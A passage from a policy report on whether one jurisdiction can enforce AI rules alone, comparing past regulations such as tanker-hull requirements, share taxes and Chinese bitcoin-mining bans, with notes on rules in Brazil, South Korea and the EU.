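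State enforcement may change sooner. Democrats also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, and Benesch describes attorneys general as the main enforcers of AI rules. But an attorney general can enforce only the laws a state has, and winning that office doesn't give a party control of the legislature.

### Whether one jurisdiction can act alone

Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI to be much less effective without international coordination. *How to Count AIs* is more optimistic and thinks that if major jurisdictions adopted its registry, others would have strong incentives to follow. Older rules in other fields support each view in different circumstances:

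| Rule | What it depended on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US requirement for double hulls on oil tankers (1990) | Entering US waters | An international requirement followed in 1992. |
| British tax on share purchases | Buying shares in a British company, wherever the buyer is | The tax is still in force. |
| Swedish tax on share trading (1984) | Using a Swedish broker | More than half of trading in Swedish shares had moved to London by 1990, and Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. |
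| German minimum capital of €25,000 for a limited company | Forming the company in Germany | Many founders formed British companies instead, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type that needs only €1. |
| Chinese ban on bitcoin mining (2021) | Running the computers in China | Many miners moved abroad, and worldwide mining recovered within months. |

The rules that lasted applied to something businesses couldn't get elsewhere, such as access to American ports or shares in a British company. People avoided the other rules by moving a broker, a registration or some computers to another jurisdiction.

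A duty to have a human review decisions about residents is fairly hard to evade, because an insurer that moves its software abroad still has customers in the country. The EU's AI Act covers systems run from abroad if their output is used in the EU. A limit on AI trading is more likely to be effective if it applies to shares in local companies wherever they are traded. A ban on forming AI-run companies is easy to evade unless it also covers AI-run foreign companies that do business locally. Bans on AI control of cryptocurrency are the hardest to enforce, because an AI agent may not need local customers or a local bank.

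Rules can also change as they spread. Brazil's 2018 data protection law included a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed, much like the GDPR's. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a clause requiring a human to do the review, saying it would harm start-ups, so a company can have another program do it. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of high-impact systems, but the government postponed fines for at least a year.

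These cases show that one large market can protect its own residents from some AI decisions without a treaty. Such protection does less to address the competition between countries that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because a rule that covers every insurer selling in one country doesn't slow automation elsewhere. The EU's delay of its oversight duties and Colorado's retreat suggest that pressure to weaken a rule can begin before it takes effect.
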